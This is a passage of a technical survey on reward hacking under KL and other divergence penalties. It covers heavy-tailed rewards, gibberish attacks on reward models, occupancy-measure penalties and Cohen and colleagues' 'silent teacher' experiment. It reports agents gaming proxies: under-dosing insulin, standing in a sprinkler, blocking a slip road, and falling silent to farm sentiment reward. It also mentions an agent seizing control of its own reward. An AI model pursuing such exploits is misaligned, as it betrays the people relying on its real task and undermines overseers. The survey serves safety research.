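El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines which applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the gap are independent, and finds that the effect also depends on how the two are related. In one of its examples, large gaps tend to occur with poor results, and the goal falls to zero faster when the gap has a lighter tail.

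The theorem also doesn't show that training will find these policies. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family among many that score well. Under an ordinary KL penalty, they think the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which may leave room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, an agent can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the scoring error, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the average score is large, the agent loses little by giving up quality, and it can use the divergence this frees up for more extreme exploits. They expect true utility to end up near its starting level, but they argue this informally and don't prove it.

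Strictly speaking, neither a model's scores nor a plant's losses can be heavy-tailed, because both have a maximum. A model with a limit on text length can produce only finitely many texts, and the damage a plant can cause is also limited. A maximum rules out an unlimited average, but the average can still rise by a large amount. If damage at the plant could never exceed £1 billion, the second row of the table would barely change.

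According to the post, heavy tails are likely in quantities such as personal wealth, sensor errors and the returns on financial assets. Agents in simulated worlds have exploited faults in the simulated physics to produce values thousands of times larger than normal. An agent trained to maximise its expected wealth might accept a tiny chance of hacking its own bank account to show an absurdly large balance, which would not benefit its owners.

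One remedy is to bound the reward. Researchers who trained agents on Atari games did this by clipping every change in score to between −1 and 1. Bounding works if the extreme values are mistakes, but if they are real, a trading agent could receive the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a large one, and so have no incentive to avoid the ruinous loss in particular.

### Would anyone notice?

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* originally warned that it could be "impossible" to tell such a policy from the base policy by its behavior, since it behaves normally almost all the time. A commenter objected that the agent would have to take some of the extreme trajectories during training to learn the policy, and people could see them then. The commenter argued that if the rewards were large enough to change the policy despite being so rare, they should be trivial to catch as outliers.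 The criticism was accepted in a reply, and "impossible" was changed to "difficult".

The plant example supports the commenter only for agents that learn by trial and error. Under the reference policy, damage above £10 million happens once in a trillion days, so an agent that learns only from what it has tried would almost certainly never encounter it. The commenter allowed for one exception, an agent that works out how its reward is calculated and then goes straight to the extreme action without having practised it. The reply raised a related worry about future training methods in which an agent learns from situations it imagines, where people can't inspect the rewards. Watching such an agent run is a slow way to find out whether it causes disasters. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, an observer would need about 3,000 days in the second row of the table and about 300,000 days in the third.

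A commenter also asked what happens if utility and error are both heavy-tailed. The answer was that almost anything could happen, because bounding the KL divergence puts no real limit on the average of either. Predicting more requires knowing how the two are related and how the agent searches.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Developers usually train language models against a reward model, a network trained on human judgments to score answers. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but the chat model is a much more realistic reference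 policy than one that produces random tokens.

Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, only two or three points above the chat model's average, and the chat model's probability of writing it was about e^−1340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same divergence, a policy could instead always give an answer from the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's answers. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme scores grow faster than their improbability in nats, and the search found no scores that did this.

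Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fitted a normal curve to the top fifth of scores from a newer reward model on competition mathematics. The fit was good in all the examples shown, even though the rest of each distribution was far from normal. *BEACON* (2025) found roughly normal scores from another reward model, with occasional very low ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) scored 8,192 answers to each of four questions and found that all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, which an agent looking for high rewards can't exploit.

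These tests rarely have data from the part of the tail that matters. If someone recorded the chemical plant's damage for 30,000 days, the worst day would typically cost about £35,000, whereas the construction depends on days that cost £10 million. The investigator has to extrapolate from the shape of the observed tail, and *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily that goes wrong. Zhou measured the toxicity of language models' answers and estimated the tail index, which is 0 for an exponential tail and 1/3 for the plant's damage. With 2,000 prompts, disturbing a model's inputs seemed to raise its index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Other estimates suggested very heavy tails, with an index of 0.9 to 1.2, but only because the toxicity scores could not go above 1 and piled up near that limit. When Zhou converted the scores to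 an unbounded scale, the tails were light. The errors Zhou found all made tails look heavier or more different than they were, but small samples can mislead in either direction. Kwa and colleagues did check how their estimate for Starling changed with the threshold for "extreme". If the tail were heavy, the estimate should have settled on a value, but on the chat model's texts it never did.

A more intensive search can also find far higher scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce nonsense that averaged 43.8 on a leading reward model, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers and −3.4 for random tokens. But they used no KL penalty, and an ordinary model would hardly ever write such text, so the attack does not show that a policy can reach these scores at a small KL divergence.

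### Light tails are not enough

Even if reward models are light-tailed, optimising against them can still go wrong. Theorem 4 predicts that real quality should rise as optimisation continues, but Gao and colleagues found that it eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and utility are not independent. They also show that it is not enough for the error to be zero on average at every level of quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is exact for unusually good or bad answers but has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary ones. Selecting for ever higher scores then yields ordinary answers with lucky errors, and their average quality never gets much more than one standard deviation above the overall mean.

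Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study the same effect when a model writes N answers and submits the one with the highest score. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25 for wrong ones. With few answers, a correct one usually wins because correct answers score higher on average. With many, the winning score is extremely high, and most such scores come from wrong answers because their distribution is wider. Their formula puts the crossover at about 3,000 answers, beyond which accuracy falls towards zero. Choosing the best of 3,000 can produce a KL divergence of up to about 7 nats, so this failure needs a much larger budget than the heavy-tailed one.

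### Training with a Rényi limit

If large probability ratios are the problem, a developer can use a penalty that reacts to them more strongly. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argued that KL penalties are too weak to prevent overoptimisation, and changed one line of a common training method to bring in chi-squared divergence instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, generalise this with Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

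D_α(Q‖P) = ln(Σ Q(x)^α P(x)^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. In the plant example, the divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 to 13.8 to 18.4 nats down the table, while the KL divergence falls.

The order α also changes the form of the best policy. Under a KL limit, the best policy multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its score. Under a Rényi limit, it normally drops every answer below some threshold and multiplies the probability of each remaining answer in proportion to its height above the threshold, raised to the power 1/(α − 1). Take two answers that are 10 and 100 points above the threshold. At order 2, the second answer's multiplier is 10 times the first's, and at order 10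 it is only 1.3 times the first's. Under a KL limit with a penalty weight of 1, it would be e^90 times the first's. At infinite order, all answers above the threshold get the same multiplier, and the policy is a quantilizer.

Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit keeps the average reward finite for heavy tails that fall off like e^(−t^θ), where θ can be any positive number. This class does not include power laws such as the plant's t^−3, which need the chi-squared bound instead. Their bound also allows a positive gain even when the two policies are identical, so it rules out unlimited gains but is little help with small budgets.

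Their first experiment tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A small reward model provided the training signal, and a stronger one, not used in training, stood in for true quality. Because ordinary reward models seem to be light-tailed, they made the tails heavy by raising each standardised score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers. At the eighth power, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, while a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They trained for up to 1,500 steps with Rényi orders from 1 (KL divergence) to 10, and evaluated the model every 10 steps on 128 new prompts.

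With the KL penalty and heavy-tailed scores, the training reward generally kept rising, but the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With orders of 2 and above, the stronger model's score usually rose and then levelled off. Quality also levelled off with orders from 2 to 10 when the heavy tails came instead from random noise added to the scores.

The comparison may overstate the advantage of the Rényi penalties. All runs gave the divergence a weight of 1, and for any pair of policies, a higher-order Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence. The higher-order penalties were therefore stricter as well as different in kind, and a larger weight on the KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse.

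In the second experiment, the extreme scores came from the gibberish attack rather than from a formula. The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts. The reward model under attack read the trained model's tokens using a different vocabulary, which turned the sentences into nonsense. The researchers compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, and checked the results with a separate reward model. Under the KL penalty, the attacked reward model's score kept rising while the separate model's score rose and then fell. Under the Rényi penalties, both scores rose together and levelled off, and the upper tail of the rewards was thinner, especially at order 4. This is decent evidence that the Rényi penalties restrain the search for extreme scores, but much weaker evidence that they produce better answers, because the separate reward model was also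 grading scrambled text.

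## Simulated insulin dosing: close in actions, far apart in results

At the chemical plant, a few extreme days caused all the extra harm. Harm can also build up from many small changes, none of them unusual. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan trained an agent to dose insulin for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, whose blood glucose rises dangerously without it. The true reward was a standard measure of the risk to a patient's health, but the agent learned from a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin. The reference policy was a neural network that imitated a conventional dosing controller.

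An agent trained this way became more likely to give slightly less insulin at each step. Its action distribution stayed close to that of the reference policy, but the patients' typical glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each reduced dose leaves a patient's glucose 1 mg/dL higher than it would have been, and the body removes 1% of any excess before the next dose. The excess levels off at 100 mg/dL, where the amount removed equals the amount added. That would take a patient from a healthy 110 to 210, well above the usual upper limit of 180. The reference controller would respond to rising glucose with larger doses, so the agent has to give slightly less than those doses too.

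As with the courier's traffic lights, whether the two policies were close depends on how many decisions we count. If the reference doses at any given glucose level follow a bell curve, and the agent's doses follow the same curve shifted down by a tenth of a standard deviation, the KL divergence is 0.005 nats for one dose and 5 nats for 1,000.

### Where a policy spends its time

Laidlaw and colleagues propose measuring distance between occupancy measures instead. For a state s (here, the patient's condition) and an action a (the dose), the occupancy measure is

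μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(state s and action a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps from t = 0. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the occupancies add to 1. With γ at 0.99, the value in the glucose experiment, the first 100 steps receive nearly two thirds of the weight.

A policy's average reward, with the same discounting, is the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average reward for any R, even one that nobody has written down. If patients spend 5% of their time above the healthy range under the reference policy and 60% under the new one, the total variation distance between the occupancy measures is at least 0.55, however similar the individual doses are.

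### How small errors add up

The courier who ran one red light in a thousand was likely to run at least one in a month. The harm from such a deviation depends on what happens afterwards. In imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert, a classic result is that the total harm from errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

To see why, suppose the agent makes an error with probability ε at each step, and after its first error it is in unfamiliar situations where every step costs 1. An error at the first of T steps costs T, and an error at the last step costs 1. The expected cost is therefore at most

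ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε at 0.1%, the agent takes an average of 0.055 bad steps in a 10-step task, 4.9 in a 100-step task and 368 in a 1,000-step task. The growth slows towards the end only because most runs have already gone wrong. If the agent always recovered within ten steps, the 1,000-step task would contain at most 10 bad steps on average. A limit on the deviation at each step that is adequate when the environment corrects errors can therefore be useless when errors compound.

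### A guarantee for occupancy measures

The chi-squared theorem introduced earlier is Theorem 5.1 in *Correlated Proxies*. Here χ² is the divergence between occupancy measures, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The theorem assumes that r is above zero and that the new policy only takes actions that the reference policy sometimes takes in the same state. The second assumption is needed because the proxy could be wrong by any amount on states and actions that the reference policy never visits.

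The theorem suggests training an agent on the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − r²), so a less reliable proxy gets a stronger penalty. This protects against a loss but doesn't guarantee an improvement. With a correlation of 0.3 and a divergence of 1, the theorem can guarantee a gain of at most 0.15 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where the theorem never guarantees a gain above zero, even though some policy beats the reference on both rewards.

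Liu, Sun and Zheng derive a tighter bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by working out the worst true reward that fits the known correlation. With gains again in standard deviations under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the tighter bound guarantees a true gain of 0.8 standard deviations, while Theorem 5.1 guarantees 0.5. Both bounds reach zero at a divergence of about 2.8 in this example, so the agent can diverge no further under the tighter bound before it loses the guarantee of no loss.

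### No guarantee from the average action

Theorem A.5 is the corresponding negative result for penalties on the average distance between action distributions, for a broad family of measures that includes KL and chi-squared divergence. For every such penalty, however it grows with distance, and every correlation below 1, there is an environment in which some policy scores higher than the reference on the penalised proxy but earns less true reward.

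The proof uses an environment with four states. Two of them only help to set the correlation. We can call the other two "healthy", where the true reward is 1 and the proxy reward is −1, and "ill", where these values are reversed. A patient who falls ill never recovers. Under the reference policy, the chance of falling ill at each step is 1 − γ, and the new policy doubles it. The table gives the results for a correlation of 0.5.

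| Discount factor | Chance of falling ill per step | Average action KL, in nats | Total action KL, in nats | Occupancy KL, in nats | Fall in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% → 20% | 0.0038 | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.080 |
| 0.99 | 1% → 2% | 0.00033 | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.083 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.00003 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.083 |

From each row to the next, the average action distance falls about tenfold, while the damage hardly changes. The proxy rises by as much as the true reward falls, so with a high enough discount factor, the proxy gain outweighs any given penalty on the average action distance.

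The total does not shrink in this way. The total action KL adds up the divergence at every step, with the usual discounting, and is 1/(1 − γ) times the average. It also limits the occupancy divergence. Choosing a random moment in a trajectory and recording only the state and action at that moment is a form of processing, and processing cannot increase distance. Therefore

occupancy KL ≤ average action KL / (1 − γ)

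The theorem is thus compatible with limits on whole trajectories, such as Bostock's KL budget. But a penalty on the per-step average must take into account how long the effects of an action last. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a developer can limit the occupancy divergence to 0.1 nats by limiting the average action divergence to 0.001 nats.

The occupancy penalty from Theorem 5.1 also works here. In the second row, the new policy gains 0.083 in proxy reward but loses about 0.145 to the penalty, so the agent scores higher by keeping the reference policy.

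### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit:

- In the glucose simulator, the proxy favoured cheap treatment over health.
- In a pandemic simulator, the agent set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost.
- In a traffic simulator, the agent controlled some of the cars that were joining a motorway. The aim was short journeys, and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, a car stopped on the slip road for ever, so the motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind it waited.
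- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes. The proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, from where every tomato appeared to be watered.
- A chatbot with 1.4 billion parameters learned from a reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion stood in for the true reward.

The occupancy divergence is impossible to calculate exactly in the larger simulators, so the researchers estimated it with a second neural network. This network learns to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the reference policy, and its confidence is used to estimate the probability ratio. Training alternates between updating this network and updating the agent, whose reward is reduced where the estimated ratio is high.

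They trained each combination with five random seeds and many penalty weights. The table shows the median true reward at the best weight for each penalty.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | State-action occupancy chi-squared | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
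| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as action | Not tested |

The penalties differed most in the glucose simulator, where the occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, and the action penalties achieved none. In the pandemic simulator, the action penalties also made no real difference, and the occupancy penalty achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement. A version of the occupancy penalty that compared only states did somewhat better there, at −10.24 with KL divergence. It lets the agent reach familiar states through unfamiliar actions, but the theorem covers it only if the rewards depend on the state alone.

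In traffic, action penalties worked well. The KL version achieved 70% of the possible improvement, compared with 84% for the occupancy penalty. For the chatbot, chi-squared divergence did slightly better than KL and was more reliable, probably because it penalizes extreme probability ratios more heavily. Another language model compared the chatbot's answers with the reference policy's, and the chi-squared version won between 52% and 54% of the time in all five runs. The KL version won between 12% and 54% of the time, because one of its five runs learned to exploit the proxy.

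### The failures were mostly mild

These results are weaker evidence for the objection than the glucose example first suggests. Action penalties with a well-chosen weight did not lead to disaster in any of the five environments. In the glucose simulator, they left the patients about as well off as the reference policy did, while the agent without a penalty did eight times worse. However, the developer lost the chance to improve on the reference policy.

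The choice of weight matters a great deal, though. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 settings of the action penalties in the glucose simulator, and the median result was below the reference policy in all of them. The score was −84,100 with a KL weight of 0.015, −154,500 with 0.006, and −459,900 with 0.0015. The change was even sharper in traffic, where raising the KL weight from 0.0001 to 0.00025 improved the score from −45,720 to −1,330. Occupancy penalties failed in the same way when they were too weak.

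The researchers found the best weights by checking the true reward, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, a developer normally can't do. The theorem gives a formula for the weight, but the experiments did not follow it closely. In the glucose, traffic and tomato environments, the best weight was 0.2 times the proxy's standard deviation. The formula gives a weight that low only if the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.98, and with a smaller weight than the formula's, the true reward may fall even when the penalised score rises. The largest weight they tried in the glucose simulator suits a proxy that has almost no correlation with the true reward. At that weight, the occupancy penalty produced a score of −113,300, well below the reference policy's. In theory a stronger penalty should keep the agent closer to the reference, so errors in training or in the estimated distance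 probably caused the low score.

The estimate is a weak point in general. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with the original method still visited states that the reference policy never visited, because the second network received too few updates to recognise them. More thorough training greatly reduced these visits. They found none in the glucose and pandemic simulators, but say the network may have missed rare events. Laidlaw and colleagues also had to cap the penalty at each step because training crashed without a cap. The cap weakens the penalty on the most extreme ratios, which chi-squared divergence would otherwise penalise most heavily.

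### The remedy is still a distance

Like any distance, an occupancy divergence can be small when the harm is large, even if it is measured perfectly. Suppose patients spend one step in a million in a crisis that costs 1,000,000, so the average cost is 1 per step. If the new policy raises this to one step in 10,000, the average cost becomes 100, but the chi-squared divergence is only about 0.01. The theorem still holds, because the standard deviation of the cost under the old policy is 1,000 and the increase is about a tenth of that. But a developer who doesn't know how bad the crisis is can't convert standard deviations into lives or money.

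The penalty can also prevent good changes, because the best policy may be far from the reference. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this in four small grid worlds. They compared a safe reference policy, a policy trained on the true reward and a policy that exploited the proxy. They then asked whether any penalty weight would rank the good policy first. If J is the proxy score and D is the occupancy distance from the reference, the weight λ has to satisfy two conditions:

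λ × D(good) < J(good) − J(reference)

λ × (D(exploit) − D(good)) > J(exploit) − J(good)

The weight must be small enough to make the improvement worthwhile and large enough to make the exploit unattractive. Suppose the reference scores 1, the good policy 3 and the exploit 10, at distances of 0, 2 and 3. No weight meets both conditions, because it would have to be below 1 for the good policy to beat the reference and above 7 for the good policy to beat the exploit.

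In one of the four grid worlds, no penalty weight worked in any of ten runs, regardless of the divergence used or how randomness was added to the policies. In the other three, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from none to all. The test does not show that training with a penalty would cause harm, since an agent might learn a fourth policy that is safe and moderately good. The result also depends on the reference policy. One of the four environments was a tomato-watering task like the one where Laidlaw and colleagues had their greatest success. Laidlaw and colleagues' reference policy was trained on the true reward and then acted at random 10% of the time, so it already did most of what a good policy would do.

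Opryshko and colleagues propose judging each new piece of experience by its likely results. Their method trains one copy of the agent with the experience and one without it, then predicts how well each would do under the agent's current estimate of reward. It rejects the experience if the copy trained with it is predicted to do worse. In all their tasks, this performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. But the method needs initial data that contain no exploits, and in the tomato task it worked only when the predictions came from a model of the world that the misleading reward could not distort.

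### From single answers to long tasks

For a chatbot that answers one question at a time, the action divergence and the occupancy divergence are equal. The question comes from a fixed set, the whole answer is a single action, and the conversation then ends, so the model cannot change which situations it encounters.

They are also equal for KL divergence if we treat each token as an action and add up the divergence over all tokens. The state is then the text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. The equality also holds for an agent that uses tools if the state is the full transcript, because the probabilities of the tools' replies cancel. It fails if the state is the condition of the world, such as the contents of a database, because many transcripts can lead to the same condition. The total over the transcript is then an upper limit on the distance between world states, but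 in a long task this limit can be large even if the average per token is small.

Researchers training language models have recently run into the same problem. Developers generate a batch of answers with one version of a model, then update the model several times on those answers. To allow for the change, they weight each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and stop pushing a token's probability further when its ratio leaves a narrow range. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured these ratios over long answers and found that the ratios for individual tokens stayed fairly stable, but the ratio for the text leading up to each token drifted steadily away from 1.

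The exact correction for a token is the product of the ratios of all tokens up to and including it. If each of 20,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more probable, the whole text becomes about 480 million times more probable. Such products vary too much to train with, so Cai and colleagues use their geometric mean, which is 1.001 in this example. They allow this mean to deviate by 20% at the first token but by only 0.03% to 0.04% at the end of the longest answers.

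This made training more stable. Two common methods, one that corrects each token separately and one that applies an average ratio to the whole answer, eventually collapsed as the KL divergence grew, while the new method kept improving. The new method averaged 41.0% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 27.7% and 35.1% for the other two. But a newer method that corrects only individual tokens reached 40.5%, so correcting for the preceding text may not be essential for good results. The tests used single answers to mathematics and programming problems, and an agent that works for hours with real tools may drift differently.

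Several theoretical papers reach similar conclusions about length. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that answer length plays much the same role in guarantees of improvement as 1/(1 − γ) does in ordinary reinforcement learning. According to *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the error in the classic guarantees grows with the square of the length, which makes them worthless for long tasks. Its tighter bounds grow more slowly, one of them in proportion to length, and its training method discards any answer in which a token has moved too far. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the cumulative change in each answer and sets the strictest limits on the earliest tokens, because changes there affect everything that follows. Cai and colleagues, by contrast, give the earliest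 tokens the most freedom.

All of these limits would need changes to serve as safety bounds. They measure distance from the version of the model that produced the latest batch, so they move as the model changes. They are also too loose for rare harms. Under the limits in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, a text of 20,000 tokens could become about 3,000 times more probable in one round.

The aims of stable training and safety can conflict. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to chi-squared penalties on tokens because rare tokens can dominate them, and they limit the absolute change in a token's probability instead. This helps a model explore unusual but useful words, but a limit of 0.2 would also let the probability of a token that begins a destructive command rise from one in a million to 20%.

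## A teacher that learned to say nothing: closeness to an imitation of people

The parcel company could measure distance from what its couriers actually did, but developers of language models have no such record, because nobody can state the probability that a careful person would write a given sentence. They instead measure distance from a model trained to predict people's writing. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue that this substitution undermines the guarantee. A predictor is trained on only a sample of human conduct, so it has to assign some probability to acts that the people would never commit. An agent that optimises against the predictor can build its whole policy from such acts.

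### Two small distances and an infinite one

Training a model B to imitate trusted people T makes KL(T‖B) small, and the safety limit keeps KL(A‖B) small for the optimised agent A. The developer wants KL(A‖T) to be small, but the other two being small doesn't guarantee this, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. For distances on a map, that inequality means that two towns each within five miles of a third are within ten miles of each other.

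In the paper's counterexample, the people (T) have a coin that never lands heads, while the imitation (B) and the agent (A) both use a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. Then KL(A‖B) is zero, and KL(T‖B) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. But KL(A‖T) is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the people never do, and it stays infinite for any nonzero chance of heads.

Ordinary training does little to remove such errors. A predictor's loss is large when people do something to which it gave almost no probability, but rises very little when it gives a small probability to something they never do. If couriers never run red lights and the model puts the chance at one in a thousand, the error adds 0.001 nats per light to the model's loss. An agent that always runs one particular light is then 6.9 nats from the model and infinitely far from the couriers.

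### Why a new situation loosens the limit

The main theorem is about a predictor called Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can run exactly. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data, gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^−n, and then shifts weight towards the programs that predict well. Shorter programs start with more weight, which makes this a formal version of Occam's razor.

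Suppose the predictor has watched people for years when something happens for the first time. Call this event E. For any program that predicts people well, there is a longer twin that behaves identically until E and from then on searches for actions that earn close to the maximum reward. The extra code has to describe the event, the reward function and a target score, and it needs a fixed number of bits for the search itself. In total,

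Δ = K(event) + K(reward function) + K(target) + constant

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes each item. The twin's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Until E happens the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data about people can favour one over the other. Since every program has a twin, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when E arrives. For any sequence of actions a after that,

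imitation's probability of a ≥ 2^−Δ × reward-seeking policy's probability of a

The log-ratio is never more than Δ bits, so the reward-seeking policy's KL divergence from the imitation is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. This is the proof of Theorem 1. (The target is an awkward item to describe, because the proof multiplies it by the probability that the predictor gave to the entire history. But the theorem allows any target below the maximum, so one can choose a convenient number at some cost in reward.)

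Neither the length of time the agent acts nor the amount of data about people appears in this bound. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new event takes longer to describe. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also wait without using any of its budget, by imitating people faithfully until something new happens.

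How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ. A budget of 20 nats is 29 bits, less than four characters of plain text, and a search routine would normally take far more. The theorem gives only an upper limit on how many nats the agent needs to abandon human conduct, so a 20-nat budget may or may not be safe. But it does establish that this number is fixed and that a developer can't raise it much by collecting more data. If the developer lets the budget grow with the length of the task, it will eventually be large enough for the agent to abandon human conduct.

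The proof of Proposition 2 also has less practical relevance than it seems to, because it relies on simple events such as "step number 10^100 has arrived", which no agent will reach. As a more ordinary example of new events, Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The theorem itself is only about reward. For the claim that near-maximal reward is dangerous, they rely on other work, which argues, for instance, that an agent could secure such reward permanently by taking control of how people reward it.

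The same imitation is much less worrying if nobody optimises against it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would cause human extinction. One is that "accomplish X" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator may settle on the simpler one. They reply that a model in which people behave like people in most contexts and like perfect optimisers in a few special ones is a curiously cumbersome explanation of the data. The twins in Theorem 1 are cumbersome in this way, which is why they have so little weight. If that weight is one in a trillion, an imitator that samples from its own predictions will practically never follow a twin, but an agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by 27.6 nats can follow one every time.

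### The silent teacher

To see whether something similar happens in a real system, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The reference policy was the language model Mixtral, before any training to be helpful. At the time, it was close to the state of the art at predicting text. Mixtral also wrote the student's lines. A small sentiment model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

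They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and penalties strong enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a hard limit into the agent. At each token, a network sets how much of the remaining KL budget to use, and the agent blends Mixtral's distribution with the network's own so that the result diverges from Mixtral's by no more than that amount. The total budget for a conversation was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

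With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model rated its empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Because empty turns use very few tokens, many more fit into a conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to make room for more. With 10 nats, it could not change the spacing or force silence every time, but it used almost all its budget moving in that direction, with moderate success.

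Most of the distance from the imitation built up in the first few replies. Further silence added little, because a model that predicts text assigns a high probability to an established pattern continuing. For example, suppose the imitation assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a teacher who never speaks, and otherwise gives each reply a 1% chance of being empty.

| Empty reply | Chance under the imitation, given the replies so far | Cost of making it certain, in nats |
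|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00% | 4.61 |
| Second | 1.01% | 4.60 |
| Third | 1.98% | 3.92 |
| Fourth | 50.5% | 0.68 |
| Fifth | 99.0% | 0.01 |
| Sixth | 99.99% | 0.0001 |

The total never exceeds 13.8 nats, however long the conversation lasts. An agent with a budget of 20 nats could use that much in every conversation, and one with a budget of 10 nats could do so in about three quarters of them.

The researchers then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare transcripts in pairs. The table shows how often it preferred the agent with the larger budget, counting Mixtral's budget as zero. The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points.

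| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The limit kept the agent close to Mixtral, as intended. If an agent within 10 nats of Mixtral always behaves in a certain way, Mixtral must behave that way in at least one in about 22,000 (e^10) conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was further from the people than from Mixtral, which imitates them. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not count such conversations, and text collected from the web may well contain blank forms and broken transcripts.

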